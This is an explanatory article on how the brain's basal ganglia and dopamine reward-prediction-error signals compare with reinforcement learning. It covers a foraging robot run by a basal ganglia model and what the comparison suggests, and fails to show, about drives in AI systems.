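# What the brain's goal-selection circuits suggest about motivation in AI systems

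## How the basal ganglia and reinforcement learning are compared

The basal ganglia are a group of linked structures deep in the brain that help determine which action, plan or thought goes ahead. Reinforcement learning is a family of artificial intelligence (AI) methods in which a program improves by trial and error, using a score for how well things went. Psychologists and engineers studied learning from reward separately for much of the twentieth century. Collins recounts in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that their work converged towards the end of the century, when researchers found that the activity of brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, is much like an error signal in some of these programs.

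Since then, some people who study AI have used the resemblance to reason about motivation in machines. They have tried to predict what artificial agents will come to want, explain how an agent could lose a want, and propose ways to build wants in deliberately. A more exact term than "want" is "drive". A drive, such as hunger, is a standing disposition to seek or avoid a kind of outcome, and its strength can rise and fall. Much of the disagreement is about whether anything in a game-playing program or a chatbot counts as a drive.

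### One decision through the loop

A hungry person at a street corner can walk left to the usual noodle bar or right to a new café, but their legs can't take them both ways at once. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, call this kind of conflict a selection problem, in which two or more competing systems need the same limited resource at the same time. They propose that the basal ganglia evolved as a central device for solving it.

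Suppose both plans begin as activity in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Cortical neurons excite neurons in the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia, where their signals meet dopamine arriving from the midbrain. Most striatal neurons are inhibitory, meaning that when one fires, the cells it contacts fire less. The output nuclei (clusters of neurons) are the internal globus pallidus and the reticular part of the substantia nigra. They fire all the time, inhibiting movement centres in the brainstem and the thalamus, a relay that excites the cortex. Actions are therefore held back by default, and neither turn goes ahead if the striatum stays quiet.

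The direct pathway lifts the restraint. Striatal neurons linked to the left turn inhibit the output neurons that hold it back. This frees the thalamus to excite the cortex, which strengthens the plan to turn left. The indirect pathway also passes through the external globus pallidus, whose neurons normally inhibit the output nuclei. When the striatum silences those neurons, the output nuclei fire more and the restraint tightens. *Basal ganglia*, a chapter in the online textbook Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, gives a way to remember the difference by counting minus signs. The direct pathway has two inhibitory links between the striatum and thalamus, which cancel out, while the indirect pathway has three, which leave a net inhibitory effect.

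The frontal cortex also has a shortcut, the hyperdirect pathway, to the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that excites the output nuclei. *Basal ganglia for beginners* (Rocha, Freire and colleagues, 2023) describes this pathway as a source of rapid inhibition. If a bicycle bell rings just as the walker steps off the kerb, this pathway would plausibly stop the step.

Dopamine shifts the balance between the pathways on two timescales. In the moment, as Rocha and colleagues explain, it makes direct-pathway neurons easier to excite, through D1 receptors, and indirect-pathway neurons harder to excite, through D2 receptors, so more dopamine means less restraint. Dopamine also has a longer-lasting effect on the connections onto these neurons. A short burst strengthens those onto direct-pathway neurons and weakens those onto indirect-pathway neurons, and a dip does the reverse, so behaviour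 followed by a burst becomes more likely next time. The comparison with reinforcement learning rests mostly on this lasting effect.

The textbook chapter likens the direct pathway to a green traffic light, which lets cars through without pushing them. If the basal ganglia work this way, they can release an action, such as walking to the noodle bar, but the plan and much of the urgency behind it must come from elsewhere.

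The model of one pathway for Go and one for No has critics. The historical review *Segregation of D1 and D2 dopamine receptors* traces it to clinical disorders in which some patients cannot start movements and others cannot hold back excessive ones, as if one pathway were overpowering the other. In ordinary movement, however, both pathways are active together. *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways* describes a rival model, in which the direct pathway selects the wanted action while the indirect pathway suppresses its competitors. In a left turn, for example, the direct pathway would release the turn while the indirect pathway held back a right turn.

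It is also unsettled how sharply the basal ganglia select among plans. Redgrave and colleagues suppose that the plan with the most support gets full control of the body and the others get none. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience leans towards a graded account for movement, in which the basal ganglia raise or lower activity in many muscle groups in parallel and the final choice happens further downstream. It allows that regions dealing with goals may be more all-or-nothing. It also reports newer anatomy that the simple diagram leaves out, including fibres that run from the external globus pallidus back to the striatum.

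Finally, the basal ganglia form several loops with the cortex. Separate regions of the basal ganglia connect with cortical areas for movement, thinking and emotion, and the circuit looks broadly similar in each loop. Deciding to eat out and lifting the left foot probably use different loops with much the same circuitry.

### Reward, value and policy

In reinforcement learning terms, the street corner is a state, the walker is an agent, and turning left or right is an action. Reward is the signal a learning algorithm uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. Suppose the reward is 6 for eating the noodles, 9 for eating the café's lunch, and 0 for every step of the walk.

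A policy is the rule or network that turns a situation into an action, and it can involve chance. For example, the walker's policy might be to go left to the noodle bar nine times in ten and right to the café otherwise.

Value is a learned estimate of the reward still to come from a given situation. Standing at the corner brings no reward at all, yet the corner has value because lunch is near. The quantity that the estimate approximates is

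V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. E means an average over everything that might happen, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Put both restaurants two steps away and set γ at 0.9. The noodles are then worth 0.81 × 6, or about 4.9, from the corner, and the café about 7.3. With the nine-in-ten habit the corner's value is about 5.1. If the walker always turned right it would be 7.3, although neither the street nor the food had changed. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, accordingly defines value relative to a policy: it measures how good a situation is for an agent that behaves in a particular way.

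Some programs split the work between an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates value. *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (Barto, 1995) explains why. Reward often comes after many actions, and a single number at the end doesn't show which actions helped or what the agent should have done instead. The critic gives the actor feedback along the way. Suppose the walker turns right for once, and the critic's estimate rises from 5.1 at the corner to 8.1 on the café's street. The actor can strengthen its tendency to turn right there before any food appears. That increase, adjusted for the discount, is a reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward expected before.

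Barto further divides the critic into a fixed part and an adaptive part. The fixed part holds what evolution wired in, such as a good score for sugar on the tongue. The adaptive part learns from experience that the café's street is worth reaching. Barto also notes that this sort of feedback need not involve pleasure or pain. The word "reward" can lead people to assume that it does, which causes a good deal of confusion about AI. In the technical sense, a reward is something that changes an agent, whether or not the agent comes to want it.

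### Which part matches which

The usual mapping treats the upper (dorsal) striatum as the actor, the lower (ventral) striatum as the critic, and dopamine as the reward prediction error, which serves as the teaching signal. *Real-Time Recurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an anatomical reason for assigning dopamine this role: dopamine fibres reach both parts of the striatum, just as an actor-critic program uses one error signal to update both components.

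The comparison is looser for the cortex, which is treated as the source of candidate plans. A simple reinforcement learning program chooses from a list of actions written by a programmer, so it doesn't have to generate options such as trying the café. The brain has no such list. Redgrave and colleagues propose that "command systems" compete for control of the body, and they place these systems at every level of the brain, not just in the cortex.

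Another difficulty is that the classic actor-critic model learns from behaviour its own actor produced, whereas other parts of the brain drive behaviour alongside the basal ganglia. *Action-modulated midbrain dopamine activity arises from distributed control policies* (2022) argues that the classic model fails when these other controllers contribute. It proposes adding a term for actions to the dopamine signal, which keeps the actor-critic idea but means that dopamine no longer corresponds exactly to reward error. Jensen also reports that the simple account of dopamine has been challenged.

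Barto's warning most relevant to motivation is that it is deceptive to identify the actor with a whole animal. An animal probably contains many actor-critic subsystems, and the "actions" of some may be signals to other brain regions, such as the frontal cortex, rather than direct movements. Even a perfect account of what one actor learns to do would therefore not fully explain what the animal wants. An AI agent controlled end to end by a single network may have no such subsystems, or may have quite different ones.

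### Same problem, same algorithm, same motivation

"The brain works like this, so AI will too" can mean that the two systems face the same problem, solve it with the same algorithm, or end up with the same kind of motivation. Writers can easily argue for one of these claims and then conclude another.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* describes this scheme. Niv and Langdon (2016), in *Reinforcement learning with Marr*, observe that many people treat reinforcement learning as the model case for it, and review questions that remain open at every level. Motivation is not one of Marr's levels. It depends heavily on what counts as reward and on the agent's past experience, which a description of the algorithm doesn't specify.

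Two systems can face the same problem without having similar motivations. Redgrave and colleagues describe a robot controller, designed by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that stacks behaviours in layers with fixed priorities. A higher layer can block the output of a lower one, but not the reverse. In a two-layer version, the lower layer might roll the robot forward while the higher one turns it away from walls. The wheels cannot do both at once, so the controller faces a true selection problem, which it solves every time a wall comes near. Yet the robot learns nothing, has no estimate of how bad a collision would be, and avoids walls as strongly after a hundred collisions as after none. Wall avoidance could be called a drive, but its strength would never change, and it would lack most of what makes hunger interesting.

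A shared algorithm does not guarantee a shared motivation either. If two walkers learn by identical rules, but one is rewarded for taste and the other for saving money, after a month they will prefer different places for lunch. Collins says more generally that the same algorithm in the same environment is certain to produce very different behaviour if state, action and reward are defined differently. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a more extreme example using MuZero, a program that learns to play games by planning ahead. He writes that if its programmers set the reward permanently to zero, it would emit random outputs forever. The learning machinery would still be there, but no output would earn more reward than any other.

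Different algorithms can also produce the same behavior. Jensen describes programs that learn a value for each action and programs that adjust their policy directly. Given the same rewards and enough experience, either kind could send the walker to the café. So an AI system might share a human drive because it had similar rewards and experience, even if it doesn't run the brain's algorithm, though that claim would need its own evidence.

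Of the three claims, the shared problem is the easiest to establish but supports the least, since almost any agent with one body and several possible actions has to select among them. The shared algorithm is contested in its details. *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning* (Jaskir and Frank, 2023) points out that the basal ganglia, unlike artificial agents, rely on opposed pathways that dopamine continually adjusts. People worried about AI usually care about the third claim, shared motivation, but this comparison is incomplete even on the brain side, because Collins lists the reward function of animals as an open question.

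### Prediction and design

The comparison also serves two purposes that call for different evidence. One is to predict how existing AI systems behave. An existing system either has the relevant property or lacks it, so someone who expects a trained program to develop something like hunger should be able to identify a part of the program, or at least a pattern in its behaviour, that rises and falls as hunger does. A general likeness between dopamine and an error signal is not enough evidence for that prediction.

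Byrnes doubts that conclusions carry over in this way. He argues that large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating human text, and that they and reinforcement learning agents are "profoundly different algorithm classes". He is arguing directly against the hope that well-behaved chatbots show future brain-like systems to be safe. If his argument holds, it also rules out inferring chatbot drives from human drives. But developers now train language models with rewards too, so it is debatable how distinct the two classes are.

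The other purpose is design. Byrnes asks how people could safely use an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do every intelligent thing people can, if someone built it on the brain's principles of learning. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, which announced the end of the original series, he expected such a system to differ from any known algorithm but to share its safety-relevant features with actor-critic methods that plan using a learned model of the world. This is still a prediction, but a conditional one, with little bearing on a future in which nobody builds such a system.

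A designer depends less than a forecaster on the neuroscience being right, because a machine based on mistaken neuroscience may still work. Engineers can find out by testing it, at least while it is weak enough to test safely. But accurate neuroscience does not make a design good. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, that coordinate aggression, and others that coordinate parenting. A faithful copy would include both. Byrnes describes the future program as having a slot for its reward function that programmers can fill however they like, but he says nobody yet knows what to put there so that the system would care whether people live or die.

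## A robot controlled by a model of the basal ganglia

The selection problem has more than one workable solution. Redgrave and colleagues compare several by imagining an animal that can feed, drink or escape, but only one at a time. Each behaviour has a salience, meaning its urgency at that moment, which depends on what is nearby and on the state of the animal's body.

In one design, every behaviour has an inhibitory connection to every other. The most active behaviour suppresses its rivals, they suppress it less in return, and its lead grows until it alone controls the muscles. In another design, each behaviour sends its salience to a central switch, which releases the most urgent behaviour and holds back the rest. Redgrave and colleagues think the basal ganglia are such a switch.

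### The case for a central switch

Redgrave and colleagues base part of their argument for a central switch on wiring. With n behaviours, mutual inhibition takes n(n − 1) connections, because each behaviour needs a line to every other. A central switch takes 2n, one line in and one line out for each behaviour. Both designs need six connections for three behaviours, but for 50, mutual inhibition needs 2,450 and a switch needs 100. Adding a fifty-first behaviour takes another 100 connections under mutual inhibition and two with a switch. Neural activity uses a lot of energy, so they expect evolution to favour the design with fewer connections, at least where the competing systems are scattered across the brain.

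They also argue that a separate switch makes the rest of the system easier to change. If the connections between behaviours determine which one the animal performs, a change that improves drinking might also affect when the animal flees.

These are reasons why a switch would be useful, but evolution doesn't always produce what is useful, and animal experiments give more direct evidence. Rats can still eat, groom, mate and defend themselves after losing most of the forebrain, but damage to the relevant parts of the basal ganglia seriously disrupts these behaviours. When researchers use drugs to remove the inhibition of a midbrain centre for orienting, a rat seems unable to resist turning towards anything that touches its whiskers and biting it. It still coordinates its head and mouth without difficulty, so the circuits that produce the bite seem to lie outside the basal ganglia, which normally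 determine whether those circuits run.

Redgrave and colleagues expect a good deal of selection to happen throughout the brain, not just in the basal ganglia. They suggest that mutual inhibition also operates over short distances inside the basal ganglia.

### Why a selector needs persistence

Suppose an animal's food and water are at opposite ends of a field. The salience of feeding is 0.50 and that of drinking is 0.49, and each mouthful or sip lowers the corresponding salience by 0.02. A switch that always picks the action with the higher salience sends the animal to the food. After one mouthful, the salience of feeding is 0.48, so the animal walks across the field to drink. After one sip, the salience of drinking is 0.47, so it walks back again. It spends nearly all its time walking, a failure that Redgrave and colleagues call dithering.

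If whichever behaviour is under way gets a bonus of 0.10, the animal takes six mouthfuls before it switches to drinking, crosses the field once, and takes eleven sips before it turns round. If the bonus were too large, the animal would go on eating while a fox approached. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that in the brain the bonus could come from a feedback loop in which releasing a behaviour also strengthens the support for it.

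### The robot and its five behaviours

In *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, Prescott, Montes González, Gurney, Redgrave and colleagues (2006) tested whether a simulation of the circuit could do this job in a physical machine. They had observed that hungry rats in an unfamiliar arena at first keep to the walls, and later fetch food from the middle and carry it to a corner to eat. In place of the rat, they used a wheeled robot six centimetres across, with a gripper and short-range sensors, in a walled square 55 centimetres wide. Small cylinders represented food, and lit corners represented nests.

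The robot had five behaviours, and two numbers called hunger and fear helped set the salience of each. The weights below show how much a full unit of hunger or fear added to or subtracted from that salience.

| Behaviour | What the robot does | Hunger | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder-seek | Looks for a cylinder | +0.45 | −0.06 |
| Cylinder-pickup | Backs up, lowers the arm and grips | +0.18 | −0.18 |
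| Wall-seek | Looks for a wall | 0 | +0.18 |
| Wall-follow | Travels along a wall | 0 | +0.21 |
| Cylinder-deposit | Releases the cylinder in a nest | +0.18 | 0 |

What the robot sensed also counted. For example, the full rule for looking for a cylinder was

salience = 0.45 × hunger − 0.06 × fear − 0.12 × cylinder − 0.12 × gripper

where "cylinder" is +1 if one is nearby and −1 if not, and "gripper" is +1 if it holds something and −1 if it is empty. Looking for food therefore became less urgent once the robot had found some.

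Three behaviours could also raise their own salience while they were running, through what the paper calls a busy signal. To pick up a cylinder, for example, the robot had to back away to make room for its arm, and its sensors could then no longer detect the cylinder. That alone cut the salience of picking it up by 0.42, so the robot might have abandoned the grasp halfway through. To prevent this, the busy signal added 0.78 until the arm was safely back up.

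### How the model selects

About seven times a second, a computer calculated the five saliences and fed them into the simulated basal ganglia, which had a separate channel for each behaviour. Each channel's output restrained its behaviour. The striatum in each channel inhibited only that channel's output, while the subthalamic nucleus excited the outputs of all five. High salience in one channel therefore lowered that channel's output, which released its behaviour, and raised the outputs that restrained the others. Feedback through the thalamus gave the selected behaviour further support.

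The output then acted as a gate on movement:

gate = 1 − output ÷ 0.169

A channel's output is 0.169 when no behaviour has any salience. At or above that level, the gate is shut. At half that level, the behaviour's commands reach the motors at half strength, and at zero they reach them at full strength. The robot added together the commands that passed through the five gates, so if two gates were open at once, its wheels and gripper received a mixture of commands.

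In five trials of five minutes each, the model selected cleanly on 84.4% of time steps, with one gate fully open and the others shut. On 9.7% it opened gates only partly, and on 5.9% it selected nothing. It never released one behaviour fully while partly releasing another. The robot typically began by finding a wall and following it, and later collected cylinders and took them to a nest. It sat still when both hunger and fear were low.

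On 10.1% of time steps, the robot persisted with a behaviour that had a lower salience than its closest rival. The published rules let us estimate the saliences in one trial. For a robot beside a wall, with an empty gripper and no cylinder nearby, following the wall starts with a salience of 0.44 and looking for a cylinder starts with 0.27. As fear falls and hunger rises, the two saliences meet at about 0.41 after 30 seconds. The robot kept following the wall until 52 seconds, when the salience was about 0.39 for following the wall and 0.52 for looking for a cylinder.

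The program contained no plan to take food home, although the foraging trips look planned. Finding a cylinder changed what the robot sensed, which changed the saliences and so triggered the next behaviour. If the robot failed to grip the cylinder, it went back to searching, and if it reached a nest early, it could drop the cylinder without following a wall first. Someone who infers an AI agent's goals from how orderly its behaviour is could wrongly conclude that this robot had such a plan.

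Prescott and colleagues also added 0.4 to every salience. A selector that picks the largest number would have behaved as before, since the differences were unchanged. The robot, however, completed no foraging trips in five two-minute trials. It repeatedly approached a cylinder, backed up as if to grip it, then drove forward with its arm still raised, pushing the cylinder along. When the robot backed up and lost sight of the cylinder, the gate for searching opened as well. This weakened the feedback that kept the pickup sequence and its busy signal going, so searching took over until the robot found the same cylinder again. Prescott and colleagues compare this to animals in conflict, which may alternate between two actions or perform only the first part of one.

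The paper calls its result an existence proof, which seems right, because it shows that a circuit arranged like the basal ganglia can select actions well enough to run a small robot. The paper doesn't compare the model with a simpler selector on the same task, but it cites a separate robot survival task in which a version of the model did better than a standard winner-takes-all rule.

### Lowering and raising dopamine

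The 2006 experiments kept simulated dopamine at a constant level of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when the same team changed that level. Dopamine in this model only adjusts the strength of inputs and has no role in learning. At a level λ, it multiplies the input to the direct pathway by 1 + λ and the input to the indirect pathway by 1 − λ, so more dopamine makes every gate easier to open.

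The team tried 18 levels between 0.03 and 0.46, initially with five two-minute trials at each. A trial succeeded if the robot found and followed a wall, and later left a cylinder in a nest. All 30 trials between 0.20 and 0.28 succeeded. Every trial at 0.12 or below failed, as did every trial at 0.46. Most of the other levels gave mixed results.

With too little dopamine, the robot moved slowly, and at the lowest levels it couldn't start moving at all, although stronger sensory or motivational input partly relieved this. With too much dopamine, losing behaviours interfered with the robot's movements as it carried out the selected one, and it sometimes switched between behaviours more often.

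Some of this might reflect how the designers set up the robot, since they had used a dopamine level of 0.2 throughout the earlier work. But they also tested the simulated circuit without a robot, on pairs of saliences across the full range from 0 to 1, and it selected most cleanly at a dopamine level of about 0.22. Persistence also depended on dopamine in those tests. When persistence was greatest, a rival needed 176% of the current winner's salience to take over.

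The robot that couldn't start moving is the most interesting case for thinking about motivation. Its hunger still rose on schedule and made looking for food more salient, but the gate stayed shut. Someone who saw only the motionless robot might conclude that it had lost its appetite. The designers could check by looking up the hunger number, but they couldn't do that with a patient who has too little dopamine.

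### Drives that the designers wrote

The hunger number started at 0.2, rose by 0.0015 at each time step up to a maximum of 1, and fell to zero when the robot left a cylinder in a nest. The cylinder supplied no energy, so unlike an animal's hunger, the number didn't track any need of the robot's body. Fear started at 1 and fell by 0.0007 at each step until it reached zero. Nothing in the arena could raise it again, so it was less like a drive than hunger, which could both rise and fall.

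The designers also set the weight of each drive by hand. They chose weights to produce close competitions, then adjusted them while watching the robot until it behaved sensibly. The robot never learned that cylinders were worth collecting. If the designers had changed the weight for hunger from 0.45 to zero, little would have driven the robot to look for cylinders, however well its model of the basal ganglia worked.

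The experiment therefore shows how drives can compete, but not how an agent acquires them. Prescott and colleagues deliberately left out learning, though they say the model could in principle learn its saliences from experience. This omission matters for the comparison with AI because developers who train an agent with rewards usually don't explicitly program drives such as hunger. They have to find out after training what the agent seeks and how strongly.

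### Does the final choice happen downstream?

Computational Cognitive Neuroscience favours a graded account, in which circuits in the midbrain and spinal cord make the final selection, and the direct and indirect pathways act rather like votes for and against each action. An action can win despite many votes against it, which would explain why neurons in both pathways are active during the same movement.

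The chapter also draws on anatomy and studies of brain damage. In the rat, roughly 2.8 million striatal neurons in each hemisphere feed into only about 30,000 output neurons. That narrowing looks suited to selecting one action, but 30,000 neurons are still enough to adjust many of the body's 600 or so muscles separately. Many studies also find that animals with damage to the basal ganglia can still start movements but control them less well once they are under way. The chapter suggests that the inability to start comes from an imbalance between the pathways, with too much activity in the one that holds actions back. This is a problem for a strict version of the central switch, because losing the only switch should make it very difficult to choose an action.

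Both sides cite recordings from rats that Gulley and colleagues published in 1999. Among output neurons whose firing changed with movement, 79% fired more and 21% fired less. Prescott and colleagues take the first group to be restraining the losing actions, which should outnumber the winners. Their robot, with one winner and four losers, would give 80% and 20%, though the match is this close partly because the robot happens to have five behaviours. The textbook chapter counts the study as evidence for graded control of many muscles in parallel. To tell which interpretation is right, researchers would need to know whether each neuron's firing follows a whole action or the position of a particular body part.

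The robot can't settle this either. Its designers placed the simulated basal ganglia between the behaviours and the wheels, with no other selector after them, so any selection had to happen there. The model's channels also carried whole behaviours, such as following a wall, whereas much of the evidence for graded control concerns muscles.

### Gates that nobody built

Engineers built the gates into the robot. Most AI systems have no part labelled as a basal ganglia, so any resemblance would have to develop during training.

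Researchers have looked for this in memory rather than movement. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience describes a model in which the basal ganglia act through the thalamus to lock a goal into the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the cortex, so that it stays active while the animal pursues it. This kind of memory gate controls when new information enters and when the old contents are kept. Traylor and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a task modelled on human tests of working memory. They built no gates into the network, but after training, its attention mechanism, which controls how information passes between positions in a sequence, had specialised in ways that resembled separate gates for storing and retrieving information.

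That is some evidence that a shared problem can lead to a similar solution without anyone copying the brain. However, the task required selective memory, so training favored it. A small network trained on one task is also weak evidence about a large chatbot. The network had nothing corresponding to the robot's hunger, either. A gate can control which information a network uses next without giving the network a lasting tendency to seek one outcome over another.

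## Dopamine and the reward prediction error

The designers of the foraging robot decided in advance how much hunger should add to its search for food. Animals have to learn many such things for themselves, for example that a particular sound means sugar water is coming. The usual explanation is that they learn through brief changes in dopamine that carry a reward prediction error. Good evidence supports this theory, but several research groups now argue that dopamine carries something else, at least in some parts of the striatum.

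### How the error moves from reward to cue

Many reinforcement learning programs calculate the error at every step, with the formula

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here δ (delta) is the error, s is the situation the agent has just left, s′ is the one it has just entered, and r is the reward it received on the way. V(s) and V(s′) are the agent's estimates of the value of those situations, and γ is the discount factor. Researchers call δ the temporal-difference error because it compares estimates from neighbouring moments. For the walker who turned towards the café, δ was 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 5.1, or about 2.2.

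The critic then corrects its old estimate by a fraction of the error:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

where α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The actor uses the same δ to make the action it just took more likely, or less likely if δ is negative.

Suppose a mouse hears a tone and then receives sugar water, a reward of 1. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting, and the tone's value starts at zero. Nothing follows the drink, so V(s′) is zero and the error at the reward is 1 minus the tone's value. On the fourth trial, the experimenter withholds the water.

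| Trial | Error at the tone | Error when the reward is due | Tone's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no reward) | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

The tone also produces an error because the mouse can't predict when it will sound. Just before the tone, the mouse expects roughly nothing, and the tone raises that expectation to the value the tone has acquired so far. Over the first three trials, the positive error therefore shrinks at the reward and grows at the tone. When the water fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 0.875, and the tone loses half its value. Two more trials without water would reduce that value to about 0.22 and then 0.11.

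### The recordings behind the theory

In the 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded the activity of single dopamine neurons in monkeys as they received rewards such as fruit juice. In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague argued that the firing of these neurons behaved like the temporal-difference error. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describes three conditions that became the classic evidence. An unpredicted reward produced a brief burst of firing. Once the animal had learned that a cue predicted the reward, the burst came at the cue instead of at the reward. If the reward then did not arrive, firing dipped below its normal level.

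These are the signs in the table: positive at the reward on trial 1, positive at the tone later on, and negative on trial 4. Starkweather and Uchida call the correspondence exceptional in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors*. The dip on trial 4 is probably the most persuasive evidence. No stimulus reaches the animal when the juice is due, so the neurons must be responding to an expectation that includes the timing. A pleasure signal would have no obvious reason to dip, and a surprise signal should rise.

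The reward in the formula also seems to reflect the reward's value to the animal rather than its physical amount. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (2014) compared two gambles that each gave 0.65 ml of liquid on average. One gave 0.5 or 0.8 ml with equal probability, and the other gave 0.1 or 1.2 ml. The researchers fed the recorded dopamine responses into a temporal-difference model instead of the volumes. The model learned a higher value for the riskier gamble, which the animals had also preferred in their choices. A model trained on the volumes would have valued both gambles equally.

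The brain's wiring also provides evidence. Computing the error requires a subtraction, and *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) argues that a fixed circuit can perform it. In this proposal, the striatum's value signal first raises the activity of dopamine neurons and then, after a short delay, lowers it, so the net signal is the change in value.

Recordings alone can't show that dopamine causes learning. To test whether it does, researchers use optogenetics, genetically altering neurons so that light switches them on or off. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* (2024) lists such experiments among the evidence for the prediction-error theory. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how strongly the researchers stimulated the neurons, which later became a point of dispute.

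### Neurons that encode a spread of outcomes

A single value is an average, so it can't distinguish a tone that brings either 1 or 9 drops of water, with equal chances, from a tone that always brings 5 drops. Both have a value of 5. Distributional reinforcement learning can distinguish them because it uses many estimates instead of one.

Suppose one estimate responds three times as strongly to positive errors as to negative ones. With the risky tone, it stops moving when the two pulls cancel:

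3 × (9 − V) = V − 1

which gives V = 7. An estimate with the opposite bias settles at 3, and an unbiased one at 5. If the mouse now gets 6 drops, that is better than expected for the estimates at 3 and 5 but worse than expected for the one at 7. For the tone that always brings 5 drops, all three settle at 5. The gaps between the estimates therefore show how uncertain the outcome is.

Dabney and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern in the dopamine neurons of mice, and *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* lists their findings. The neurons differed in their reversal points, the size of reward at which their response switched from a dip to a burst, and in how heavily they weighted good surprises against bad ones. Neurons that gave more weight to good surprises needed a larger reward to produce a burst, as in the example above. The researchers could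 reconstruct the range of rewards on offer from the responses of the whole group.

The correlation between reversal points and bias is the important result, because random variation among neurons could spread out their reversal points but would not be expected to make those points correlate with each neuron's bias. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar relationship in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region. Those neurons also differed in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises.

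These findings extend the prediction-error theory more than they challenge it. Each neuron still appears to compare the reward received with the reward expected. However, the brain may use a range of values for the same outcome at once, which makes it harder to talk about *the* value of an outcome to an animal.

### Learning backwards from rewards

Temporal-difference learning works forwards, estimating how much reward tends to follow a cue such as a tone. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes that animals instead work backwards from rewards to their likely causes.

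The two directions can give very different answers. If a tone sounds 20 times and water comes 10 times, always after a tone, then looking forwards, a tone brings water half the time, while looking backwards, a tone came before every reward. The model compares this backward figure with how often a tone comes before any given moment, since a constant tone would come before everything. In this model, a burst of dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to learn what causes it. Jeong and colleagues concluded that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum, fits this account and does not convey reward prediction error.

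Researchers can compare the theories by giving animals extra rewards unrelated to the cue. *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies* describes an experiment in which two cues predicted two different foods, and one of the foods also arrived without either cue. The rats became less keen to approach when they met the cue for that food. A standard reinforcement learning model did not easily explain the changes in dopamine, but a model based on causal relationships did better.

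In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) replied with a similar experiment in mice that included an extra condition. When the additional rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in response to the original cue, and their dopamine response to it shrank. When a different cue preceded the additional rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. Qian and colleagues argue that these results conflict with the backward-looking model, but that temporal-difference learning can explain them.

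Their explanation depends on what the mouse expects between trials. If the cue is worth 0.9 and waiting is worth nothing, the cue's arrival produces an error of 0.9. Unannounced rewards make waiting worth something, say 0.4, and the error at the cue falls to 0.5, even though the cue is still worth 0.9. If the extra rewards have their own cue, the mouse can attribute most of their value to that cue, and waiting remains worth almost nothing.

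This works only with what Qian and colleagues call an appropriate representation of the time between trials. Nobody can directly observe how a mouse divides up that time, so the theory's defenders have some freedom to choose a division that fits the data. The mice may also have generalised from one cue to the other, which would preserve the response to the original cue for a different reason. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) still argue for backward-looking learning controlled by dopamine.

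Another result supports the backward-looking account. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that mice learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart, in direct proportion to the gap. If rewards come ten times less often, mice learn ten times as much from each one, so the total learned in a day stays about the same. The worked example above would not produce this result, because its learning rate is 0.5 however long the gap between trials. A defender of temporal-difference learning could let α depend on the gap, but would then need to explain why it does.

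### Dopamine that rises on the way to a reward

In some experiments, dopamine climbs steadily as a rodent approaches the place where it expects a reward. A prediction error should instead stay near zero once the animal has learned the route, unless something unexpected happens. These ramps have led some researchers to think that dopamine represents value itself, which does rise as the reward gets closer.

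Experiments that suddenly teleported mice along a virtual track help show whether dopamine represents value or the change in value. When a mouse jumped closer to the goal, dopamine should step up to a new level and stay there if it represented value, but spike if it represented the change. The results favoured the change in value, but that account still has to explain the ramps.

Luke Priestley and Thomas Akam offer an explanation in *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control* (2026), a preprint that the journal eLife published with its reviews. They suggest that an animal has a slow system that stores values from experience and a fast one that works them out from a map of its surroundings. In their account, the fast system's estimates contribute to the new value in the error formula, V(s′), but not to the old value, V(s).

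A simplified calculation shows why this produces a ramp. Suppose the slow system has learned nothing and the two systems have equal influence on V(s′). Far from the goal, the fast system values the next place at 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18. Just before the goal, the fast system values the next place at 1, and the error rises to 0.45. As the slow system learns, V(s) rises and the ramp flattens.

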